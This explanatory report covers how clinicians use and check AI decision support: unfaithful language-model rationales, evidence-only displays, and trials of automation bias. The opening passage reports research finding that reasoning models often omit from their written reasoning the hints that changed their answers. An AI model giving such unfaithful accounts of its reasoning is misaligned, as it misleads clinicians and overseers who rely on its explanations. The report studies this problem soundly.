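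Abgrall and colleagues list several obstacles to reliable explanations from generative AI, including the models' complexity, companies' restrictions on access to their workings and the lack of clear benchmarks for evaluating explanations. Researchers can still test an explanation's faithfulness without that access by changing something in the question and checking whether the answer changes and whether the rationale mentions the change. Anthropic researchers did this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent of the time. Both models are now well out of date and the questions were not clinical cases, so the percentages should not be applied to a current medical product. But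 a hospital could ask a vendor to run the same kind of test.

*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) altered individual facts in questions, including medical ones, to find out which facts affected a model's answer. It then compared these with the facts that the model's explanations presented as important. Some explanations were misleading about which evidence had influenced the answer.

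An unfaithful rationale can still be useful, because a doctor can check its claims without knowing what produced the answer. Suppose the rationale says that the patient took antibiotics last month and that last year's culture grew a resistant organism. The doctor can check both claims in the record. If they are true and medically relevant, they are reasons to consider a broad-spectrum antibiotic, even if the model's answer depended on which ward the patient was on. But a faithful rationale may report that the model relied on the culture when the model had misread the culture's date.

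Checking the claims in the rationale does not reveal what it left out. Every sentence could be true even if the rationale omits a more recent culture that grew a susceptible organism. The doctor has to search the record to find that culture, and a fluent argument may make the search seem unnecessary. McCradden and Stedman raise a similar concern about a physician who uses ChatGPT to explore possible diagnoses, since an early suggestion can draw attention away from the alternatives.

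Faithfulness matters more to a hospital deciding whether to keep using the tool. If the answers depend on the ward, they may go wrong when the hospital reorganises its wards. Staff who audited only the rationales would have no warning, because every rationale would be about antibiotics and cultures. MYCIN's WHY command avoided this problem by displaying the rule the program was using.

The types of explanation differ as follows in what they let a clinician check.

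| Explanation | What the clinician can check | What remains unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Point score or short rule list | The inputs, the arithmetic and which facts the model leaves out | Whether the points or rules are right |
| Additive model | How each input affects the score, including effects that make no medical sense | Whether a plausible curve is accurate |
| Feature attribution | Whether the inputs ranked highest are correct and relevant | Whether the ranking is faithful and the score is right |
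| Heat map | Whether the model relied on an irrelevant part of the image | What the model found in the highlighted area |
| Similar past patients | Whether the patients shown are alike in ways that matter | Whether this patient will have the same outcome |
| Counterfactual or what-if score | Whether the output depends on a doubtful entry | Whether changing the patient's treatment would change the outcome |
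| Language-model rationale | Whether each factual claim matches the record | What produced the answer and what the rationale omits |

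## Designs that present evidence instead of a verdict

Explanations of a model start from its output, so the doctor has to assess the software as well as the patient. A tool can instead show the doctor evidence about the patient without giving a verdict. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) argues for such designs, which Miller calls evaluative AI.

### Miller's case against recommendations

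Miller asks readers to imagine two friends who both have excellent judgement. Bluster always says which decision is right and why, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you propose to do, gives the evidence for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you suggest, but never gives an answer. In a survey at a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster.

People may prefer other designs in practice. Miller also describes experiments by Buçinca and colleagues in which participants had to think before they saw the software's recommendation, for instance by giving their own answer first. They followed wrong recommendations slightly less often, but their overall performance did not improve significantly, and they liked these designs least.

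Miller objects that a doctor can judge a bare recommendation only by their own expertise and the tool's general accuracy, which is the same for every patient. Experts therefore tend to fall back on their own judgement, while novices rely too much on the tool. Adding an explanation is of limited help because it supports only the option the software chose. For example, it may show why a broad-spectrum drug is better than a narrow-spectrum one but not give the arguments for the narrow-spectrum one, so a doctor who is unconvinced gets no further help.

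Recommendations also fit badly with how experts decide. Miller draws on research by Gary Klein and colleagues, who found that people use intuition to pick out a few likely options and then look for evidence about each. In Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists, those who stuck to their first idea did poorly, but those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. The best decisions came from trainees who settled on an idea early and then looked for evidence against it. Software that recommends an option rarely provides the evidence against it.

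In Miller's alternative, the software may narrow the options but does not choose among them. It gives evidence for and against any option the user wants to examine. His mock-up for diagnosing skin lesions starts with seven possible diagnoses and highlights three. For basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, it lists the lesion's position on the back, its colour, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence in favour. It lists the asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour as evidence against this diagnosis.

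Miller did not test the mock-up with doctors. He recommends the approach for decisions with medium or high stakes, where a person is accountable and has time to explore the options. He accepts that users might ignore the evidence, just as many ignore explanations, and that the software would not help them judge how much each outcome matters to the patient.

### A consultation with version C

The doctor treating the stable patient leans towards the narrow drug, so the most useful part of version C is the evidence against that drug. The screen lists five items, and the doctor checks each one.

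| Item on the screen | Favours | What the doctor finds |
|---|---|---|
| A culture from 14 months ago grew a resistant bacterium | Broad drug | The laboratory report confirms it |
| Antibiotics last month | Broad drug | The patient remembers the course |
| A culture from two months ago grew a susceptible bacterium | Narrow drug | It was the same species as the older one |
| The patient is stable | Narrow drug | The last blood pressure reading is six hours old |
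| Guideline: use the broad drug after a resistant culture in the past 12 months, or if the patient is unstable | Depends on the record | The older culture falls outside the limit |

The doctor measures the blood pressure again and it is normal. Neither of the guideline's conditions applies, so the doctor prescribes the narrow drug, sends a urine culture and arranges to see the patient the next day. A colleague who disagreed could point to the item they would weigh differently. A doctor who had forgotten to look for old cultures would also have seen the one that showed resistance.

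But version C does not show the model's estimate of how likely the bacterium is to resist the narrow drug. The doctor can only guess how much a resistant culture from 14 months ago matters now that a newer one has grown a susceptible strain. Judging that takes data from many patients, like the data used to train the model behind versions A and B.

One remedy, which Miller includes among the possible features of evaluative AI, is to give each finding a weight. A common choice is the likelihood ratio,

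P(finding | resistant) / P(finding | susceptible).

Multiplying the odds of resistance by this ratio updates them for the finding. Suppose 20 per cent of similar patients have a resistant bacterium (odds of 0.25), and the ratios are 4 for the older culture, 1.5 for recent antibiotics and 0.4 for the newer culture. The odds become 0.25 × 4 × 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, a probability of about 38 per cent. If the antibiotics had been recorded for the wrong patient, the doctor could leave out the 1.5 and get 29 per cent.

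This calculation assumes that each finding is independent of the others once we know whether the bacterium is resistant. That is doubtful for two cultures from the same patient. If the screen displays the total, a hurried doctor can adopt it without reading the findings behind it.

### When checking is easier than starting again

Version C helps in this consultation because opening a culture report is quicker than searching the whole record. Fok and Weld argue more generally that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it makes the answer easier to verify than to work out from scratch. Their standard is complementary performance, in which the person and the software together do better than either alone.

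Suppose a doctor takes W minutes to work out an answer and V minutes to check the tool's answer, the check catches every error, and the tool is right with probability p. If the doctor checks first and works out the answer only after finding an error, the decision takes V + (1 − p)W minutes on average. This saves time only if V < pW. If the tool is right 85 per cent of the time and working out an answer takes ten minutes, the check has to take less than eight and a half minutes.

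If checking is reliable, even a poor tool can improve accuracy. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, a person who is right 80 per cent of the time uses software that is right only 10 per cent of the time, but the person can always tell when the software is right. By using the software's answer in those cases and their own in the rest, the person reaches an accuracy of 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82 per cent.

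Fok and Weld support their claim with a table of 29 experimental results. In 24 of them, the explanation did not let people verify the answer. Of these, 21 showed no complementary performance, and in the other three a recommendation with a confidence score was enough to produce it without an explanation. All five results with verifiable explanations showed complementary performance.

However, this is weak evidence about medicine. The five successes involved mazes, trivia and other questions with known answers. The only clinical entry is the AI Clinician experiment on sepsis treatment, which Fok and Weld count as a failure although nobody knew the right treatments. They also decided for themselves, after the results were known, which explanations allowed verification.

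Another of Fok and Weld's examples supports Miller's proposal. Suppose software has to identify the nearest of three exits from a maze. Drawing the path to one exit shows that the path exists, but not that it is the shortest. They predict, but have not tested, that people would do better if they saw the shortest path to each exit. Similarly, evidence that the broad drug would work does not show that it is a better choice than the narrow one.

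With version C, the doctor can compare the passage with the patient's record to quickly check whether the guideline calls for the broad drug. But the doctor can't tell from the screen whether today's bacterium is resistant, and will learn that only from the new culture.

### Guideline passages and retrieved studies

A quoted passage is most useful when it settles the question. Fok and Weld describe software that answers "Ulm" when asked where Einstein was born and shows a sentence from a trusted source that confirms it. They contrast this with software that wrongly classifies a film review as positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects. The highlighted words are real, but the reviewer ends up disappointed. A quotation from a medical study can mislead in the same way if it includes the benefit but omits the harm.

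A citation can also fail to support the claim it accompanies. Suppose a language model writes version C's summaries, and one of them states that the guideline recommends the broad drug after recent antibiotic use. The link might lead to a passage about kidney infections, to an edition the hospital has replaced, or to a sentence that only advises doctors to ask about recent antibiotics. Because the source exists and is on the right topic, a doctor who only glances at it may be reassured. The citation could do more harm than having no citation, which might have prompted the doctor to look the rule up.

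Developers can make this error easier to catch by showing the exact passage beside the claim, with the source's edition and date, instead of linking to a 60-page document. The doctor should also be able to open the surrounding text, since the next sentence may contain an exception. Retrieved studies take longer to check because the doctor has to confirm that the summary matches the study's findings and that the study's patients resemble the one being treated. For example, a trial in healthy young women may be a poor guide to treating an 80-year-old man with a catheter.

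Checking citations, like checking a written rationale, does not reveal what is missing. If version C's search missed two trials that favour the broad drug, the doctor could find this out only by repeating the search, which would remove most of the benefit of the tool. Before buying, the hospital could test for this problem by running the tool on questions for which a librarian has already collected the relevant studies.

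### How a list of options can steer

*Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems* (Clark, Wragg and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with seven intensive-care nurses and resident doctors at a teaching hospital in Bristol. Participants thought clinicians would accept advice more readily if the software presented it as "options available to you" rather than "you should do this". One doctor would not trust a system that kept announcing that patients were ready to leave intensive care, but would have more trust in one that listed the factors supporting discharge. Another worried that a list of three options would stop people from thinking of a fourth.

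The interviews took place in two groups and lasted about 35 minutes. No consultants took part and nobody tried a working tool, so the results show what these clinicians wanted but not whether it would improve their decisions.

The worry about lists has some experimental support. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) observed six intensive-care teams and then asked 25 physicians training in intensive care to treat four complex sepsis cases while thinking aloud. Each physician had a different AI display for three of the cases and none for the fourth. Some displays gave risk scores or summarised what earlier clinicians had done for similar patients, and one recommended a treatment.

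In one case, every display mentioned diuretics, which remove excess fluid. Of the 19 physicians who saw a display, 12 considered diuretics, and nine of those 12 gave them. Only one of the six physicians without AI considered them. Merely mentioning the treatment therefore seems to have made physicians more likely to consider it, whatever the display showed about its merits.

Descriptive information also had an effect. For another patient, one display flagged a history of heart-valve disease as unusual. Four of the five physicians who saw this looked for more signs of heart trouble, decided the problem had resolved and concluded the patient could tolerate more fluid. None of the six physicians without AI gave more than a litre. The extra fluid was the opposite of what the model would have suggested. But Sivaraman and colleagues saw no influence from lists of features the patient shared with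 similar patients.

The groups were small, so chance could explain some of these differences, and nobody knew which treatments were best. Still, the study supports the concern that version C's choice and order of evidence could influence a prescription as strongly as a verdict would. Letting the doctor add another treatment would at least reduce the risk that nobody thinks of a fourth option.

### Information with and without a recommendation

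*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches in emergency care for injured children. Thirty-five clinicians from six US health systems decided whether the child in each of 12 simulated cases needed a blood transfusion or a neurosurgical procedure. Each case had a recorded report lasting 73 to 108 seconds, after which participants had 30 more seconds to decide.

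Participants had no AI support in three cases. In another three, a display collected the child's findings as they came in and highlighted abnormalities. In the remaining six, the same display added recommendations at the end. The researchers simulated the software and made a quarter of its recommendations wrong. They analysed 816 decisions after excluding one participant with technical problems.

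| Comparison | Odds ratio for a correct decision | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Information vs no AI | 1.26 | 0.79 to 1.98 |
| Information and recommendations vs no AI | 1.80 | 1.21 to 2.70 |
| Information and recommendations vs information | 1.44 | 0.96 to 2.14 |

An odds ratio above 1 favours the first of the two conditions. Information with recommendations was the only display significantly better than no AI, but it was not significantly better than information alone, so the study does not establish that recommendations add anything. The result for information alone is compatible with either a useful benefit or a small harm. Neither display made participants slower.

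It is also unclear how the recommendations helped. Twelve participants ignored them, and for about a third of the decisions, participants answered and moved on before the recommendation appeared. Participants changed a wrong answer to a right one 15 times after seeing a correct recommendation, and changed a right answer to a wrong one twice after seeing an incorrect recommendation. Decisions were not significantly more accurate when the recommendation was correct than when it was wrong. Mastrianni and colleagues suggest that conflicting recommendations made some participants stop and think, which would be useful even when the software was wrong.

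The experiment tests Miller's proposal only indirectly, because he intends it for decisions that allow time to explore, and the display highlighted abnormal findings instead of setting out evidence for and against each treatment. The experiment does show that clinicians' preferences vary. In a survey beforehand, 17 of 19 physicians wanted the software to recommend interventions. One physician, asked about a display that showed only "medium risk", wanted to know "is it recommended, or is it not?" Participants in the experiment worried about bias from recommendations but had fewer concerns about the information, which one called "pretty objective". They may therefore have been less alert to mistakes in it.

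Few studies closely test designs that present evidence instead of a verdict. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, contrasts evaluative AI with software that recommends an answer and then defends it. It acknowledges that weighing evidence takes more effort and that people may prefer a simple recommendation. *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (2026) describes software that lets a physician compare several treatment pathways and shows what must be resolved before each can begin. The researchers did not compare physicians using the software with a human multidisciplinary team, or measure whether patients benefited.

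### Uncertainty, missing data and silence

A tool can also keep its recommendation and show how uncertain it is. In the 2026 sepsis study, moderate risk scores led some physicians to give a little fluid and watch the response before committing to a course of treatment. But a confidence score can falsely reassure users who cannot see what information is missing. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (Greengrass, 2026) therefore proposes showing the missing information alongside the score.

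Greengrass cites a study by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked on difficult eye cases with and without conversational AI. Their confidence rose with AI, even when they had changed a right answer to a wrong one. In about a third of cases, the increase was unjustified.

A tool can also withhold its recommendation when it is likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with 259 clinicians, comparing those who worked alone, those who saw every AI prediction, and those who had some predictions withheld. Withholding reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased false negatives, possibly because clinicians took a missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong.

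The experiment also gave the software an advantage it would not have on a ward, because the researchers knew the true diagnoses and withheld every wrong prediction. A real tool has to estimate which of its outputs are wrong. If version A withholds uncertain outputs, it should display a message such as "not enough information to recommend", because a doctor could mistake a blank screen for a "no".

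### Asking for the doctor's view first

Doctors are more likely to reach an answer independently if they record it before seeing the tool's, as on the day ward. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), five junior specialists made a diagnosis, saw the software's suggestions and then diagnosed again. They corrected 35 to 47 per cent of their initial errors, but sometimes replaced a correct diagnosis with a wrong suggestion.

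Abandoning right answers can easily cancel the gain from correcting wrong ones. A doctor who is right about 800 of 1,000 patients has 200 errors to correct. Correcting 40 per cent of those errors gains 80 right answers, but abandoning 10 per cent of the 800 right answers loses 80.

Evidence on whether the order matters is mixed. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. Neither order did clearly better than the AI alone. Mastrianni and colleagues describe an experiment in which non-experts under time pressure answered faster, and about as accurately, when they saw the recommendation first.

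The hospital must also decide whether the tool receives the doctor's answer. If it does, the output may shift towards that answer, and agreement between the two is again weak evidence. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports that such input can make the output better or worse. Version A could avoid this by storing the doctor's choice without passing it to the model.

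Greengrass makes the doctor's first view part of a broader framework, Bounded Reciprocal Adaptation for Clinician Engagement (BRACE), published in September 2026. "Reciprocal" means that the clinician and the software adjust to each other over time. Before showing its own list of diagnoses, the software invites the clinician to record possible diagnoses, the findings that would distinguish them, and their own level of confidence. A clinician who declines sees the software's list right away. The software then shows its uncertainty, may prompt a check, and keeps a record of unresolved possibilities for whoever takes over the patient's care.

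The software adjusts when and how it offers support for each type of case as it gains experience. BRACE forbids it to use the records it learns from to judge the clinician's competence, or to share them with the employer for appraisal. Urgent information overrides the whole sequence, such as when a patient is deteriorating or the clinician has not noticed a dangerously high potassium level.

The main prediction of BRACE, a conceptual framework, is that clinicians who do more of the reasoning while using AI will later perform better without it. Nobody has yet tested this prediction in clinical practice. Greengrass illustrates it with an invented chest-pain case and draws on research about memory, automation and education. He cites a teaching study by Bastani and colleagues in which unrestricted AI improved learners' performance during practice but left them performing worse once it was removed.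 Greengrass acknowledges that this result may not apply to clinicians, that the signals used to adjust support need validation, and that extra prompts take time in a crowded working day.

Mastrianni and colleagues describe another experiment, in which crowdsourcing workers made decisions about nutrition. Participants learned more when they saw the software's explanations without its recommendations, but not when the recommendation appeared after their own first answer. If clinicians respond similarly, asking for their view first may not preserve their skills when a verdict always follows.

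### When the tool is better than the doctor

Withholding a verdict that is usually right can mean more patients get the wrong drug. In the count of 1,000 patients, the doctor alone chose the right drug for 800, and version A chose it for 850. To match always following version A, version C would have to help the doctor correct 50 errors without causing any new ones. If it raised the doctor's accuracy only to 83 per cent, 20 more patients would get the wrong drug than with version A alone.

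A realistic concern is that withholding a tool's verdict deprives doctors of useful help. *AI Consilium* describes two earlier randomised trials by Goh and colleagues. In the first, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 alone did well. In the second, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer, and were not clearly better than GPT-4 alone. GPT-4 is now long out of date, and the more accurate its successors become, the more the evidence must help doctors to make up for not seeing the verdict.

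The doctor's time also matters. If version C's evidence takes three minutes longer to read than a verdict, 1,000 patients require 50 extra hours. A hospital might reasonably spend that time on patients for whom the model's prediction is uncertain, or whose treatment depends on their own preferences, and show a verdict for the rest. It could also show the evidence first and reveal the model's verdict after the doctor has entered a choice. The doctor would then benefit from the model's accuracy and have evidence that might settle any disagreement.

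## How to test whether clinicians catch the tool's errors

Version B's developer may intend its list of inputs to let doctors review the basis of a recommendation. Whether they can do this depends on their knowledge, their patients and their time, so somebody has to measure it. In Madrid, for instance, examples of past patients confused most of the oncologists who were shown them.

Giving clinicians some wrong outputs and counting how often they still reach the right answer is a better test than asking them whether an explanation is useful. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) found no correlation between how useful intensive-care doctors rated a tool's explanations and how closely they followed the accompanying advice.

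### Setting up the test

To compare the three versions of the antibiotic recommender, the hospital could take 20 past cases of urinary infection, hide the culture results and ask doctors to choose a drug for each patient. It could then mark their answers against the cultures.

Judging doctors by the culture result is sometimes unfair, because everything in the record can suggest a susceptible bacterium when the laboratory grows a resistant one. A doctor who chose the narrow drug in that case acted reasonably, and no display of the record would have changed the choice. The hospital could ask infectious-disease specialists, who see the record but not the tool's output, which drug was the better choice on the evidence available at the time. It could then include only patients for whom the specialists' choice matches the culture result.

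If version A is right for 85 per cent of patients, a random set of 20 would include only about three errors. The hospital needs more, perhaps six. It should use the tool's real mistakes where it can, because invented errors may be too easy for doctors to spot. Some of the six should be errors that version B's additions could expose, such as one caused by a missing culture. Others should be errors that the list of inputs can't reveal, since doctors will see those on the ward too.

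However, frequent errors may make doctors suspicious. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues addressed this in a mammography experiment. They made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

A high error rate in the test also distorts the overall score. Suppose doctors choose correctly for 95 per cent of patients when the output is right and 40 per cent when it is wrong. They would score 78.5 per cent in a test where 30 per cent of outputs are wrong, but about 87 per cent on a ward where 15 per cent are. The hospital should therefore report doctors' accuracy separately for right and wrong outputs.

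The hospital would randomly assign doctors to four groups, one working without a tool and the others using version A, B or C. Versions A and B give the same output, so any difference between their groups comes from version B's additions or from chance. The group without a tool shows how often doctors would have been right without the tool's output. If doctors in that group choose correctly in 80 per cent of the cases that the tool gets wrong, and doctors with version A do so in 30 per cent, the wrong outputs have reduced accuracy in those cases by 50 percentage points.

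Recording each doctor's choice before the output appears lets the hospital see who changed their mind. But people sometimes improve an answer just by looking at a case again, so the group without a tool should also get a second look. If the tool on the ward shows its output before doctors choose, the hospital should test that order too.

The time limit should match the time doctors have on the ward. A doctor with an hour may open culture reports that they would skip at night or with only 30 seconds, the time given in Mastrianni and colleagues' experiment. A hospital that uses the recommender on the day ward and in the emergency department would need to test it under both sets of conditions.

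### Measuring appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means following a tool when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. For a yes/no tool, four measures describe how close doctors come to this.

| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Accuracy when the tool is right | Correct final choices, divided by cases with a right output |
| Accuracy when the tool is wrong | Correct final choices, divided by cases with a wrong output |
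| Override rate when the tool is wrong (s) | Doctors who kept their own answer, divided by cases where only the doctor was right at first |
| Override rate when the tool is right (f) | Doctors who kept their own answer, divided by cases where only the tool was right at first |

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) uses two measures from Schemmer and colleagues. For a yes/no tool, with s and f as in the earlier formula for the joint accuracy of doctor and tool, "relative self-reliance" is s and "relative AI reliance" is 1 − f, the share of the tool's useful corrections that doctors accept. Ideally both would be 100 per cent. Doctors who always follow the tool score 100 per cent on relative AI reliance and zero on relative self-reliance, while doctors who always ignore it score the reverse.

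If a tool gives a number, researchers can measure how far the doctor moves towards it:

weight on advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − advice).

If a doctor first estimates the chance of resistance at 20 per cent, sees the tool's estimate of 60 per cent and settles on 30 per cent, the weight on advice is (20 − 30) / (20 − 60) = 0.25. The weight is 0 if the doctor ignores the advice and 1 if the doctor adopts it completely. It cannot be calculated if the doctor's first estimate equals the advice.

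The average weight doctors give a tool's estimates measures how much the tool influences them, not how well they tell good estimates from bad ones. Suppose half of a tool's estimates are good. Doctors who move a quarter of the way towards every estimate have an average weight of 0.25. So do doctors who move halfway towards the good estimates and ignore the bad ones. To distinguish between these two groups, the hospital has to calculate the weight separately for good and bad estimates.

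### Two versions with the same overall accuracy

In the earlier count of 1,000 patients, the doctor is right 80 per cent of the time, the tool is right 85 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. Suppose doctors always follow version A. With version B, they override 85 of the 120 outputs where only the doctor was right (s = 71 per cent) and 85 of the 170 where only the tool was right (f = 50 per cent).

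| Patients given the right drug | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| When the tool is right (850 patients) | 850 | 765 |
| When the tool is wrong (150 patients) | 0 | 85 |
| Total out of 1,000 | 850 | 850 |
| Total if the tool's accuracy falls to 70% | 700 | 800 |
| Total if the tool's accuracy rises to 95% | 950 | 883 |

A hospital that measured only overall accuracy would find no difference between the versions, although doctors catch errors only with version B. Catching errors would matter if the model became less accurate, perhaps after a change in the laboratory's equipment. If s and f stayed the same, doctors with version B would still do as well as doctors without a tool, while doctors who followed version A would do much worse. With a better model, 67 patients would not get the right drug because doctors with version B needlessly overrode the tool.

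Overall accuracy is still the usual measure. Chanda and colleagues cite a review of 519 studies of language models in health care, more than 95 per cent of which used accuracy as the main measure.

A low override rate is even weaker evidence that doctors catch the tool's errors, though a vendor might present it as a sign that they find the outputs convincing. Suppose the doctors on each of two wards override 50 of version A's 1,000 outputs. If the overridden outputs were all wrong on the first ward and all right on the second, 900 patients get the right drug on the first ward and only 800 on the second. A rate of zero could mean either that the tool made no errors or that the doctors had no time to look for any.

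### Recent trials of advice from language models

Chanda and colleagues' experiment, published in August 2026, is one of the few to measure both kinds of reliance. Forty-six physicians who treat skin conditions each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a language-model system that searches guidelines and a textbook, and the passages it cited. They rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

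Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. But how well they judged CORA's answers depended heavily on whether they thought the citations supported those answers.

| | At least one citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong at first: physician adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA wrong, physician right at first: physician kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

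The physicians checked the evidence and nearly always resisted a wrong answer when they found no support for it. They failed to resist mostly when a cited passage covered the right disease or drug but didn't establish that the answer was correct. Chanda and colleagues suggest that such a citation may be more dangerous than no citation.

The experiment can't show that the citations caused the physicians to give up right answers, because nobody saw CORA's answers without citations. The physicians also rated the passages after seeing the answer, so some may have judged a passage supportive because CORA had already persuaded them. The most worrying figure comes from only 23 decisions.

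Overall, the physicians overrode CORA in 65 per cent of the cases where only they had been right and 36 per cent of the cases where only CORA had been right, so they could distinguish right answers from wrong ones to some extent. But CORA was right far more often when the two disagreed, so the physicians kept 31 right answers of their own and rejected 61 of CORA's. The published counts imply that CORA was right in 87.5 per cent of the decisions, so the physicians would have scored about five points higher by always following it.

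*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) compared written explanations with other kinds. In one experiment, 623 lay people judged whether skin lesions were melanomas or harmless moles. In another, 153 primary care physicians named the disease in photographs of a wider range of skin conditions. Each participant saw 12 images and one of four displays: a prediction with a confidence score, a heat map, similar images or an explanation written by a language model. The prediction was wrong for two of the images each lay participant saw and, on average, for between two and three of the images each physician saw.

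Written explanations strengthened the prediction's effect on lay people, whether it was right or wrong. Right predictions raised their accuracy by 13.4 points with a written explanation and 8.6 without any explanation. Wrong predictions lowered it by 21.1 and 14.6 points respectively. The explanations also often increased lay people's confidence in wrong answers, according to Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026). MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* adds that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

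The physicians seemed to resist the AI's errors much better, since wrong predictions hardly changed their accuracy with any of the displays. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the physicians' expertise, and found that 320 medical students relied more on the AI in the same task. But the physicians named the right disease only 11.5 per cent of the time without help, so their accuracy had little room to fall. Testing physicians on cases they usually get right alone would give stronger evidence of resistance.

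Written explanations brought the physicians' confidence closer to their actual accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with written explanations and 0.08 without AI. This helps if physicians who feel unsure then order a test or ask a colleague. However, their accuracy rose by 17.7 points with written explanations and 25.8 with the prediction alone, a difference that was not statistically significant.

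Xu and colleagues also report that more physicians deferred to the AI when they saw its answer first, with the largest increase, 19 points, among those who read written explanations. Their measure of deference is crude because it counts anyone who got no image right when the AI was wrong. A physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5 per cent of the time would have about a three-in-four chance of being counted as deferential.

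A hospital may be able to help clinicians catch a tool's errors without explaining its output. Qazi, Ali and colleagues reported a randomised trial of this idea in June 2026, in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with AI training worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. This rating was the average of ratings from three language models of different families.

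The physicians who saw these warnings scored 7.6 points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). A traffic light can show the physician where to look, but it gives no medical reason to doubt a recommendation. The trial does not show how much of the gain came from the light and how much from the benchmark figure. On a ward, the light would be less useful for errors that all the models shared.

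*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) included a group without the tool, which many of these experiments lack. The researchers randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan.

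| Display | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no tool | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points, not significant | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five diagnoses, each with a short justification | 65% for the first diagnosis | 2.5 points, not significant | 63–80% for the first diagnosis |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

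Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify the model's errors, but their data support this only when the reasoning is compared with the ranked list. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as with a diagnosis alone. They did better overall with the reasoning partly because GPT-4 itself was more accurate when it wrote out its reasoning. In cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant advantage.

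The ranked list's poor result fits poorly with the FDA's 2022 view that clinicians accept a single answer more readily than one on a list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named diagnoses looked like a complete set, so radiologists stopped thinking of others. But the wrong diagnoses differed between groups, and the group shown step-by-step reasoning saw only four, so the cases may explain some of the difference between groups. The study also counted radiologists as following the model if they reached the same wrong diagnosis on their own.

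An earlier trial by Qazi's group, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), tested whether training protects physicians from automation bias. Forty-four physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. All could consult ChatGPT-4o, and about 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of ChatGPT's six recommendations.

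The physicians whose ChatGPT recommendations included errors scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 points. Only three of their six cases contained errors, so if the other three were unaffected, the loss on the flawed cases averaged about 28 points. Training did not make the physicians immune to these errors. It may have reduced their effect, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. It also had no group working without ChatGPT, so we cannot tell whether the flawed advice left physicians worse off than no advice.

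### Earlier experiments with explanations

Before these trials, researchers mostly tested heat maps and lists of factors. They mainly wanted to know whether such explanations would keep clinicians from being misled by a bad model, and the results were discouraging.

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested models with a systematic bias. In their study, 572 clinicians from hospitals in 13 US states saw nine written cases of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure (AuntMinnieEurope, *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*). Biased recommendations lowered the clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect (*AI Consilium*). A heat map should be most useful with a model like this, but the clinicians still had to recognise that the highlighted area was wrong and then work out the diagnosis themselves.

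Nagendran and colleagues studied treatment rather than diagnosis. They asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe fluid and a vasopressor for 16 patients each. For each patient, the doctors saw either no extra information, what other doctors had prescribed, a dose from the AI Clinician, or that dose with a list of the factors that had most influenced it. Each doctor saw some patients under each of these four conditions. The AI's dose changed fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 millilitres an hour without the list and 85 with it. Vasopressor doses changed by the same amount with or without the list. The explanation therefore did not make the recommendation more influential.

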